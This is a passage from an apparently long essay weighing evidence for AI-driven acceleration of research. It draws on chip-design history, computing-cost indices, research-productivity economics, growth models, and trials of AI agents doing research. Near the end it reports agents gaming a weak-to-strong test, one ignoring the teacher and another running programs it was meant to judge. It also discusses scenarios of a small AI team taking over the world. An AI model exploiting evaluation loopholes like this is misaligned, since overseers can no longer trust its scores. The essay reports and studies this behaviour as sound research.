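Compilers also made it easier to write compilers. The first Fortran compiler took about 18 person-years. Later programmers wrote new compilers in high-level languages and used existing compilers to translate them, and a simple compiler became a project for a one-semester university course. But much of that gain came from a better theory of how to analyse programming languages, which people had to work out themselves.

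### From hand-cut film to automatic layout

Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, according to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*. Chip designers at the time calculated on paper how a circuit would behave and often built a mock-up from separate components. Draughtsmen drew each layer of the chip at hundreds of times its final size, and someone cut the shapes out of red plastic film with a knife.

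Circuit simulation replaced much of the calculation and the mock-ups. In the early 1970s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, released SPICE, a program that takes a description of a circuit and solves the equations for its voltages and currents at successive moments. Mock-ups had been unreliable because separate components behave differently from tiny ones packed together on silicon. Engineers still had to invent the circuit, choose the conditions to test and judge whether the results were good enough.

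Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox made chip design possible for many more people, much as printing enlarged the pool of readers. Designers had needed detailed knowledge of the factory that would make their chip. Mead and Conway reduced this to a short list of rules, such as the minimum width of a wire, and expressed them all as multiples of a single length. If a factory learned to make smaller features, designers could shrink that length and keep the design. In 1979, students at about a dozen American universities designed chips this way, sent the files to Xerox over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and received the finished chips about a month after the submission deadline. The method did not automate anything by itself, but it made designs regular enough for software to handle.

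From the late 1980s, logic synthesis programs took over choosing gates, the small circuits that each perform one logical step. An engineer describes what the chip should do in something like a programming language, and the software finds a set of gates that does it. Other programs decide where each gate goes and draw the wires between them. People still decided what the chip should do, divided the work among its parts, and checked that the description was correct. This checking became a large share of the work on a new chip, as one would expect from Amdahl's law.

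By 2000, the standard test of computer performance included tasks used in designing computers. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) lists the 26 tasks in that year's test. One was compiling programs, and two involved placing and connecting the parts of a circuit.

### Where the time saved went

Intel's Pentium 4, released in 2000, had 42 million transistors, about 18,000 times as many as the 1971 chip. If each engineer could still have handled only as many transistors as in 1971, the Pentium 4 would have needed 18,000 times as many designers. That figure overstates what the tools achieved, because part of a modern chip is memory that repeats one small pattern millions of times. But even a fraction of that gain would far exceed the sixfold speed-up in the Fortran example.

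Each designer could handle far more than before, but the industry used this gain mostly to design more complicated chips. A new processor still took several years to develop, so the pace of new generations did not increase nearly as much.

Better design tools also affected only part of the work. Chips became denser mainly because factories learned to make smaller features, which required advances in optics, chemistry and materials. Computers could simulate some manufacturing steps, but engineers still had to build the equipment and run trials on real silicon.

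### The cost of a computation since 1850

Nordhaus collected the price and performance of 253 computing devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. One unit in his index is roughly the computing power of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80. He compared machines from different eras by chaining together a series of tests, from simple addition to modern benchmarks. To check the index, a colleague timed a modern computer on plain additions and multiplications. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the index's figure of 410 billion.

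Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion after inflation. Almost all of that fall came after the Second World War. Until the 1940s, computing had improved by around 3% a year, which Nordhaus thinks was close to the average for the whole economy. In 1946, a Japanese abacus champion still beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator at adding columns of numbers, taking an average of 75 seconds compared with the operator's 120.

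Nordhaus's statistical tests put the break in the trend at 1944, give or take a few years. The cost per computation then fell by 37% a year until 1980 and by 64% a year afterwards. These are logarithmic rates, and they mean that the cost halved about every 22 months in the first period and every 13 months in the second. A finer breakdown is less tidy:

| Period | Decline in cost (logarithmic rate per year) | Time for the cost to halve |
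|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months |

The halving times lengthened for forty years, fell sharply once and then lengthened again. If computing had been accelerating in a self-sustaining way, they should have kept getting shorter. Nordhaus could not explain the pre-1985 slowdown.

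The feedback loop cannot have caused the break in the 1940s, because the engineers who built the first electronic computers had no computers to help them. They replaced moving parts with much faster electronic ones. The loop is a more plausible cause of the acceleration after 1985, when automated chip design was spreading. But mass-produced personal computers were also replacing large machines at the time, and the tests Nordhaus used to measure performance changed.

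The rates depend on what one measures. A study of desktop computers from 1990 to 1998 found that prices, adjusted for performance, fell by 37% a year, while Nordhaus's figure for 1990–2002 is 58%. His index leaves out software and programming languages, so it misses the benefits of compilers. Businesses took much longer to turn cheaper computation into measurable output, a delay economists call the productivity paradox.

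### Moore's law and the research behind it

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors per square inch of chip had doubled every year since the invention of the integrated circuit. The pace later slowed to about one doubling every two years. Growth from 2,300 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000 implies a doubling time of just over two years.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked how much research it took to keep up this pace. They added up the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the average earnings of highly educated workers. This gave them the number of "effective researchers", meaning how many people the money could have hired, although some of it was spent on equipment. For output, they assumed that density grew at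 a constant logarithmic rate of 35% a year, which doubles it every two years.

Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but the growth rate stayed the same. Research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers, therefore fell to an eighteenth of its original level, halving about every ten years. The American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020) reports the same figures from the version published in 2020.

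The steady growth in density obscured a decline in research productivity. Jones's equation shows what might have happened if the industry had never increased its research effort. With $\lambda$ at 1, as Bloom and colleagues assume, the figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.19. The table treats the actual increase in effort as smooth.

| Year | Research effort (1971 = 1) | Density with this effort (1971 = 1) | Density if effort had stayed at its 1971 level |
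|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 2.0 | 33 | 15 |
| 1991 | 3.8 | 1,100 | 85 |
| 2001 | 7.5 | 36,000 | 310 |
| 2014 | 18 | 3.4 million | 1,200 |

If effort had stayed constant, chips in 2014 would have been about as dense as chips actually were in 1991. The next doubling would have taken just over eight years instead of two.

### Objections to the chip figures

All of Bloom and colleagues' measures show a large decline in research productivity, but its size depends on whose spending is counted. The most conservative measure gives an eightfold fall, and counting only Intel and its rival AMD gives a 352-fold fall. The 352-fold figure is misleading because Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

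Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier draft, objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, one more doubling adds over 30 million times as many transistors to the same area as the first one did, so it is not surprising if that takes 25 times as many researchers. By the table's figures, the density added per researcher each year rose about 190,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. But percentage growth is the right measure for judging whether a feedback loop can sustain itself, because each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, whatever the starting level.

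According to *Eroom's law strikes again*, Bloom and colleagues chose the wrong measure of output. People buy chips for what they can compute, and Nordhaus found that computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law between 1982 and 2001. In his data, the cost of computing also fell about 1.7 times as fast after 1980 as before. If output growth rose by that factor instead of staying constant, research productivity fell roughly tenfold rather than 18-fold. Even with this correction, research effort grew far more than the pace of progress.

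In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues question the wider conclusion that ideas are running out. They matched the patents of US firms to their research spending and growth between 1977 and 2021. Patents per research dollar rose, and firms whose patents grew faster still had faster growth in sales per worker. But the growth that remained after accounting for patents fell. Bloom and colleagues may therefore have blamed research for a slowdown that had other causes, such as changes in competition or regulation.

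This objection is stronger for the whole economy than for chips. Regulation and competition can affect how much an idea raises national productivity, but transistor density measures the technology itself. Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that fitting Jones's equation to different industries and periods requires a different $\beta$ each time, so a value from semiconductors can't simply be applied to AI research.

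### A high $r$ without a runaway

Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled almost 22 times while research effort doubled about four times. The returns parameter $r$ for chips is therefore about 5, or between 2.6 and 7 with the other measures of spending. This is higher than any of Epoch AI's central estimates for software and far above the threshold of 1.

A large fall in research productivity is thus compatible with a high $r$. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by 5.1% a year in the US economy as a whole, not very different from the 6.8% for chips. Yet Erdil and colleagues estimated that $r$ for the economy was only about 0.3. It was higher for chips because chip density grew about 25 times as fast as the economy's productivity.

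Better chips did not set off a self-sustaining acceleration because the threshold of 1 applies only when a technology supplies its own researchers, and doubling the number of transistors did not double the number of chip engineers. As long as people do the research, such an acceleration requires past progress to make further progress easier overall, with an elasticity above 1. For semiconductors, this elasticity, $1-\beta$, is about 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work by Bloom's team as evidence that this elasticity is below 1.

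The 0.8 figure already includes whatever help engineers got from simulators, synthesis and faster computers, so it is the net effect of better tools and harder problems. The tools did not fully make up for the growing difficulty of the work, though they may still have been very valuable.

Money from chip sales closed the gap. As chips improved, people found more uses for them, and the growing sales paid for more research and more engineers. Bloom and colleagues suggest that this demand could explain the rapid fall in research productivity, because it led the industry to work through the easier improvements so quickly. This was also a feedback loop, but it depended on finding more and more people.

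If AI could do all chip research, and each doubling of density also doubled the number of AI researchers, then with $\lambda$ at 1 and $r$ at 5, each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before. If the first took two years, infinitely many doublings would occur in less than five years. That is impossible, if only because manufacturers need years to build factories for new chips. Some of the research spending also went on equipment, which AI labour would not replace. If labour accounted for half of the research input, the effective $r$ would be about 2.6, which is still above the threshold but would produce a much weaker acceleration.

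### Engelbart's plan for tools that build tools

The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart set out to create a feedback loop. In 1962, he proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including how to build better computer tools. His team developed the mouse, hypertext and other tools for working together on a computer, and used them in its own work. In 1968, he demonstrated the system to about 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco.

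Forty years later, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* why the plan had not led to runaway improvement. Hanson had imagined a firm called UberTool, whose tools improve each other so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Engelbart's team seemed close to an ideal test of this idea, because it understood the potential of a powerful new technology years before others did and aimed to improve its own tools.

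In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson uses the fate of Engelbart's team to argue against expecting a small AI team to take over the world. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Even before that, its tools had not made it radically more productive, including at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much. He argued that a useful tool depends on a few big insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and that a small group cannot produce all of these alone.

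Yudkowsky's explanation in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* (2008) was instead that the tools did not help with the most important part of the work, which happens inside people's heads. Computers made it easier to cut and paste text than typewriters did, but they didn't produce better arguments. If typing is only a tenth as large a part of writing as Engelbart assumed, a tool he expected to raise productivity by 20% would raise it by 2%.

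Yudkowsky compared the use of computers to build computers with a compiler that speeds up programs. If a programmer runs the compiler on its own code, it may become 50% faster, but it does not become better at finding further improvements. He borrowed the symbol $k$ from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new fissions that each fission triggers. A chain reaction grows only if $k$ is above 1. He thought using computers to build computers was not enough to keep $k$ above 1.

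He agreed with Hanson that a small team depends on the outside world. If a team produces only 1% of the progress it relies on, making it 50% more productive speeds up that progress by 0.5%. But he drew the opposite lesson for AI. A system that could do more and more of the thinking itself would not be limited in the same way, and might take over work that Engelbart had to leave to thousands of outside engineers.

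### The two explanations against the record

Hanson's explanation fits how the chip industry developed. Research was spread across dozens of companies, and even Intel contributed only a tiny share of it in 1971. A company with slightly better design software would still have depended on other firms' equipment and materials.

But Hanson's argument is about a single team, so it cannot explain why the industry as a whole did not see runaway growth. The industry had the large community that Engelbart lacked, with its small insights and better tools every year, yet its density growth stayed roughly constant. Yudkowsky's explanation fits this better, because people remained necessary and the industry could keep its pace only by paying for much more research.

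Yudkowsky's comparison with a compiler that improves itself once fits the history of chip design less well. Chip design was automated repeatedly, and each faster generation of computers could also run the existing tools on larger designs. Hanson had asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one in 1950, "even at the task of creating better computer tools". For chip designers, the gain was surely much larger. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is whether the gain produces further gains. In *Total Nano Domination*, written a day later, he accepted that some uses of computers to improve computers came close to a repeatable cycle.

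$k$ may have stayed low because human thinking was the bottleneck, as he believed. The tools may instead have helped a great deal with the thinking, while smaller transistors posed harder problems each time. Both explanations would produce steady growth and a rising research budget, so the series cannot show whether he was right. The difference matters for AI because a machine that thinks would remove the bottleneck in human thought but would still face the harder problems.

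### What would have to be different for AI

AI could break the pattern by supplying the input that the chip industry had to keep buying. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a feedback loop through AI capabilities. Semiconductors had only the direct loop, in which past discoveries affect new ones. If the loop through capabilities becomes strong enough, progress could accelerate even with an elasticity of 0.8 from the direct loop.

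A better algorithm also needs no new factory. Yudkowsky pointed out that a laboratory result such as a 50% better chip often never led to a product, because somebody first had to find a way to manufacture it. An AI company can sometimes use a software improvement on its existing chips within days, although some improvements require a new training run. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* points out that if the software loop turned out to be too weak by itself, AI could still accelerate progress by also improving chips and their production. But that would bring back some of the delays that the computer industry faced.

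The dispute is largely about whether AI will replace researchers or become another powerful tool for them. Compilers and synthesis programs took over well-defined work, and people moved on to the decisions that remained. AI agents that write code could follow the same pattern if people still have to choose the experiments. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of "taste", the judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, as one reason human labour might remain a bottleneck. But AI systems have kept gaining skills that their developers did not program individually, whereas a compiler could never have learned to choose experiments, however fast it became.

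Hanson's point about small insights also remains open. He argued in his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*, which he quoted in the debate, that people who imagine the future tend to underestimate how much each group depends on everyone else. AI companies buy their chips and learn from outside research and millions of users. But a company that can run a million AI researchers has something like a large community of its own. It is unclear how well such a community would work, since a million copies of one model may have fewer different ideas than a million people.

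Chip makers kept adding researchers, and AI companies have increased their staff and computing power together, so neither industry has tested what happens when hiring stops. If an AI company's software progress kept its pace for several years with the same number of people and chips, its AI would be making up for the lack of additional researchers, which half a century of design tools did not do for semiconductors.

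## Economic records of how long new technologies took to matter

The cost of computing has halved every one to three years since the Second World War, yet for decades economists struggled to find any effect on national productivity. How fast a technology improves is a separate question from how fast it changes output. Automating an AI company's research directly affects only the rate of improvement.

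The diffusion lag is the time between a technology's first working use and its measurable effect on output. The simplest reason for this lag is that a new technology starts as a small part of the economy. If computers account for 1% of business spending on labour and equipment, and the computing power businesses use grows by 30% a year, computers add only about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth.

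Economists have studied this lag mostly in *general-purpose technologies*, such as steam power and electricity. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, cite a definition with four parts: the technology has a lot of room for improvement, has many uses, goes into many products and processes, and works best in combination with other technologies. The last part matters most for the lag, because a business may have to wait for those other technologies, or change how it works, before it gains much. David and Wright worry that the list of general-purpose technologies has become too long, since it now includes lasers and mass production.

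### Electric motors in American factories

American manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machines in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power for factory machinery, and only 3% of homes had electric light. David remarked in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 might have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

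The table combines these adoption figures with the productivity of US manufacturing, using data that Devine reproduces.

| Year | Motors' share of factory drive power | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | About 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour grew by about 1.2% a year in the first twenty years and 5.6% a year in the next ten. Motors had already replaced most steam power when the faster growth began.

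In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with electric motors and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, engineers put motors in the basement beside the old steam engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. This saved some money on power but left the work unchanged. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-storey buildings, and alter one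 department without stopping the others.

Scrapping a working factory to get these advantages was rarely profitable, so many owners waited until they needed a new one. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, when large regional power stations began to replace small generators. David and Wright found that productivity growth then accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause.

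Electricity may not have been the only cause of the productivity surge. The United States had largely ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a new reason to use labour carefully. David and Wright attribute the surge to both changes. We cannot tell from the timing alone how much of it would have happened without electric motors.

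In a longer version of his essay, David (1989) warned against taking the comparison between electrification and computers too literally, and the same caution applies to AI. A company can adopt a new model without putting up a new building, though it may still have to reorganise its work. The lag should also be much shorter inside an AI company, whose engineers build the tools, use them first and have few old routines to protect. Electrification is therefore better evidence about when AI might change the economy than about when it might speed up AI research.

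### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This mismatch became known as the productivity paradox. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.5% a year between the early 1970s and 1995, more slowly than in the decades before microprocessors.

US labor productivity then grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, attributed about two thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to the production and use of information technology. They had earlier explained much of the paradox of slow productivity growth despite the spread of computers by pointing out that computers were still only about 2% of the capital stock, too small a share to contribute much even though they were improving very fast.

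The productivity surge came about 24 years after the first microprocessor and half a century after the first electronic computers. After it ended, productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015, although computers continued to improve. A general-purpose technology can evidently speed up growth for a decade without permanently raising the growth rate.

### The productivity J-curve

Some of the lag may come from how statisticians measure output, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A company that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to retrain staff and redesign its processes. This work creates something valuable, but national statistics mostly count it as a cost.

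Suppose a company has 100 workers, who each produce one unit of output a year. It adopts AI and has ten of them stop production and spend three years redesigning the work. Each year of redesign raises a production worker's annual output by 0.04 units, starting the following year. In the table, the value of the redesign is the output those ten people would otherwise have produced.

| Year | Measured output | Value of redesign | Total | Measured growth | Growth of total |
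|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 93.6 | 10.4 | 104 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 97.2 | 10.8 | 108 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 112 | 0 | 112 | 15.2% | 3.7% |

Measured output stays below its starting level for three years and then jumps, which gives the curve its J shape. The statistics understate the company's performance in year 1 and exaggerate its improvement in year 4. They also count the whole gain of 12 units as higher productivity, although the company made 31.2 units of hidden investment to get it. If that investment has to earn 10% a year, about 3 of the 12 units are its return.

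Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock prices to estimate the hidden investment in the real economy. If investors value a company at far more than its buildings and equipment are worth, they presumably think it owns something the accounts leave out. After adjusting for investments connected with software and computer hardware, they estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

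This is a large correction, but stock prices also reflect market power and optimism. A low figure for AI's effect on productivity is not evidence of a J-curve, because a technology that never pays off would look the same in its first years. To tell the two apart, one would need to know how much companies are investing in reorganisation and whether those that started early are now ahead.

### More people and more ideas

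Over a much longer period, growth has accelerated enormously. In *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explains this with a feedback loop between people and ideas.

He assumes that everyone has the same chance of thinking of something useful, and that everyone can use the result. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast, in percentage terms. For most of history, he also assumes, better technology produced more food, and the population grew until income per person fell back to subsistence. If $P$ is population and $A$ is technology,

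$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \pi P \quad\text{and}\quad P \propto A^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\pi$ is how productive each person is at finding ideas, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how much extra workers add to output on a fixed amount of land. Together these give

$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{\pi}{1-\alpha}\,P.$$

In Kremer's model, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times in the section on growth models fall from 1,100 years to 40, and each is on average 0.44 times as long as the one before. That is close to Kremer's prediction of 0.5, although the individual ratios range from 0.2 to 0.7.

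Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived. By 1500, the Old World had almost 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Tasmanians had simpler tools than mainland Australians, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate, so five cases cannot isolate the effect of population. But the pattern does not depend on estimates of ancient growth rates.

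Population growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century. As people became richer they had fewer children, and growth fell from about 2% a year in the 1960s to below 1%. New ideas continued to raise incomes, but higher incomes no longer led to more people who could find further ideas. AI that can do research might restore this part of the loop, since more chips could support more AI researchers, much as more food once supported more people.

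### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fits estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of steady exponential growth. In one of his fits, output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth in each period was more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before.

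If another growth mode followed with a similar jump, the economy would double every few days or weeks. Hanson thought the data "weakly" suggested that this could happen within a century. He did not base this on any particular technology, though AI is an obvious candidate.

There are only two transitions to extrapolate from, and the result depends heavily on how one measures them. In a later essay, Hanson put the actual doubling time of the industrial economy at about 15 years. That makes industry 60 times as fast as farming instead of 144 times, and another 60-fold jump would give a doubling time of three months. A jump as large as the one from hunting to farming would bring it to about three weeks. The record also doesn't show when a new mode would begin, or whether there has to be one.

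Kremer's smooth acceleration is no safer to extrapolate. If population took 1,100 years to double from AD 1 and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, population would become infinite around 2200. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to historical data, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. World population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a curve to world output, allows for random shocks, and gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite.

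The early data are also very poor. Kremer's figure of 125,000 people in one million BC depends on an assumption about how densely early humans lived, and even the population of medieval countries is often a guess. Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so the economist Bradford DeLong, whose series Hanson used, had to infer early incomes partly from population growth. A close relationship between the two in his data is therefore not independent evidence for a theory that links them.

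The researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued that these data cannot distinguish a steady acceleration over thousands of years from a single large change around the Industrial Revolution. A single change would be much weaker evidence about future growth. Still, the data leave little doubt that growth is far faster now than it was a few thousand years ago. It would be a mistake to assume that the roughly constant growth of the past century is permanent.

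### Chollet's objection from the history of science

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. His main example was science, where discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which scientists use to make more discoveries. The numbers of scientists and publications have also grown exponentially. Yet he thought that physics had made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920.

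The growth models already include two of his reasons, that ideas get harder to find and that extra researchers get in each other's way. He added that each generation has to study longer to reach the frontier. He expected AI to face similar obstacles and, as in Amdahl's law, to be limited by whichever part had improved least.

Defenders of the explosion argument reply that a company could copy an AI researcher as often as its chips allowed, whereas each new physicist takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. This is why the growth models allow for acceleration even as ideas get harder to find.

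## Controlled tests and field studies of AI doing research and engineering

The value of copying an AI researcher depends on how much of a researcher's work the AI can do. Historical records can't show this, but experiments can test it on individual tasks. The results go out of date quickly, because a study often appears after newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

### Experienced programmers with the tools of early 2025

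The best-known trial is METR's, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

Each programmer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI for each job. As in the Wikipedia experiment, chance made the two groups of jobs comparable, so a difference in time can be attributed to AI. Because the programmers described each job before the toss, AI could not change what counted as one job. Some earlier field studies had counted lines of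 code or submitted changes, which can increase without any more work getting done.

The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. (The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.) Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

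Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, including much that nobody had written down, so they had little to learn from the AI. Becker and colleagues note that their result is consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

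The slowdown applies to the tools available from February to June 2025, so it is not evidence that AI slows programmers down in late 2026. The finding about self-reports may hold for longer, since people who had spent many hours with a tool were wrong even about whether it helped.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and over 800 tasks. The table gives the results METR (2026) published the following February, with the change in time converted into a speed.

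| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI (1 = without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so the data alone don't establish that AI helped. METR still thinks AI had probably begun to speed programmers up, and by more than the trial's estimates.

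METR had trouble keeping a control group for the trial. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the refusals. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

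Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours. AI cuts three of them to half an hour each and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 20 hours to 15.5, a saving of 22.5%. If the programmer withholds two of those three tasks from a trial, the measured saving on the remaining eight is only about 9%.

There were other problems. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they could not say how long either task had taken. Others left tasks unfinished when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one programmer finished none of those tasks.

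*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a 2026 re-analysis, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and programmers and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. Although its assumptions were deliberately chosen to favour a high figure, this is far below the several-fold gains some programmers claim. But no re-analysis can recover the times of tasks that nobody submitted, which may include those where AI helped most.

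METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this type of trial "now unreliable". METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or assigning each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The second design would stop programmers from choosing their tasks according to the coin toss, but even fewer might agree to take part, because people become less willing to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

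### Making training code run faster

Other tests give the whole task to an AI agent and compare its result with a person's. Anthropic repeats one such test whenever it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

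The 52 measures the speed of the code, not of the research, and it depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up, and the code for a frontier training run presumably has much less waste left to remove. The improvement from 3 to 52 on the same task is better evidence, because it shows how much more waste the newer model could find.

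The human baseline covers only one working day. A person with a week might get well beyond 4, but Anthropic gives no figure for that. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents of 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts on AI research tasks when time was short, but worse when there was plenty of it. The paper found no later results for these tests, so it is unclear whether people still outperform agents when given more time.

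### A weak teacher and a strong student

Making code faster requires few new ideas about AI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a real research problem, though one with a clear score. The agents had to work out how to train a strong AI model when the only available teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. People would face a similar problem in supervising AI more capable than they are.

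The score is the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's result} - \text{teacher's result}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's result}},$$

where the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on a task that involved judging which of two chat responses people would prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

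The comparison favored the agents. They had the researchers' code for the existing methods, so they could start where the researchers had stopped. They also put in about seven times the 112 hours that two people would work in seven eight-hour days. But the agents finished in less calendar time, and running more agents is much easier than hiring more people for a week.

Whether the methods work elsewhere matters more, and the results were mixed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect that they applied the method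 too simply, since they tested only one way of reading the model's preferences. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to find them.

Some agents exploited loopholes in the test. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. On the coding task, the model was supposed to judge whether programs worked, but another agent ran them instead. The researchers had to recognise these exploits before they could disqualify the entries.

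### Agents against 28 safety researchers

A later project applied the approach to ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score.

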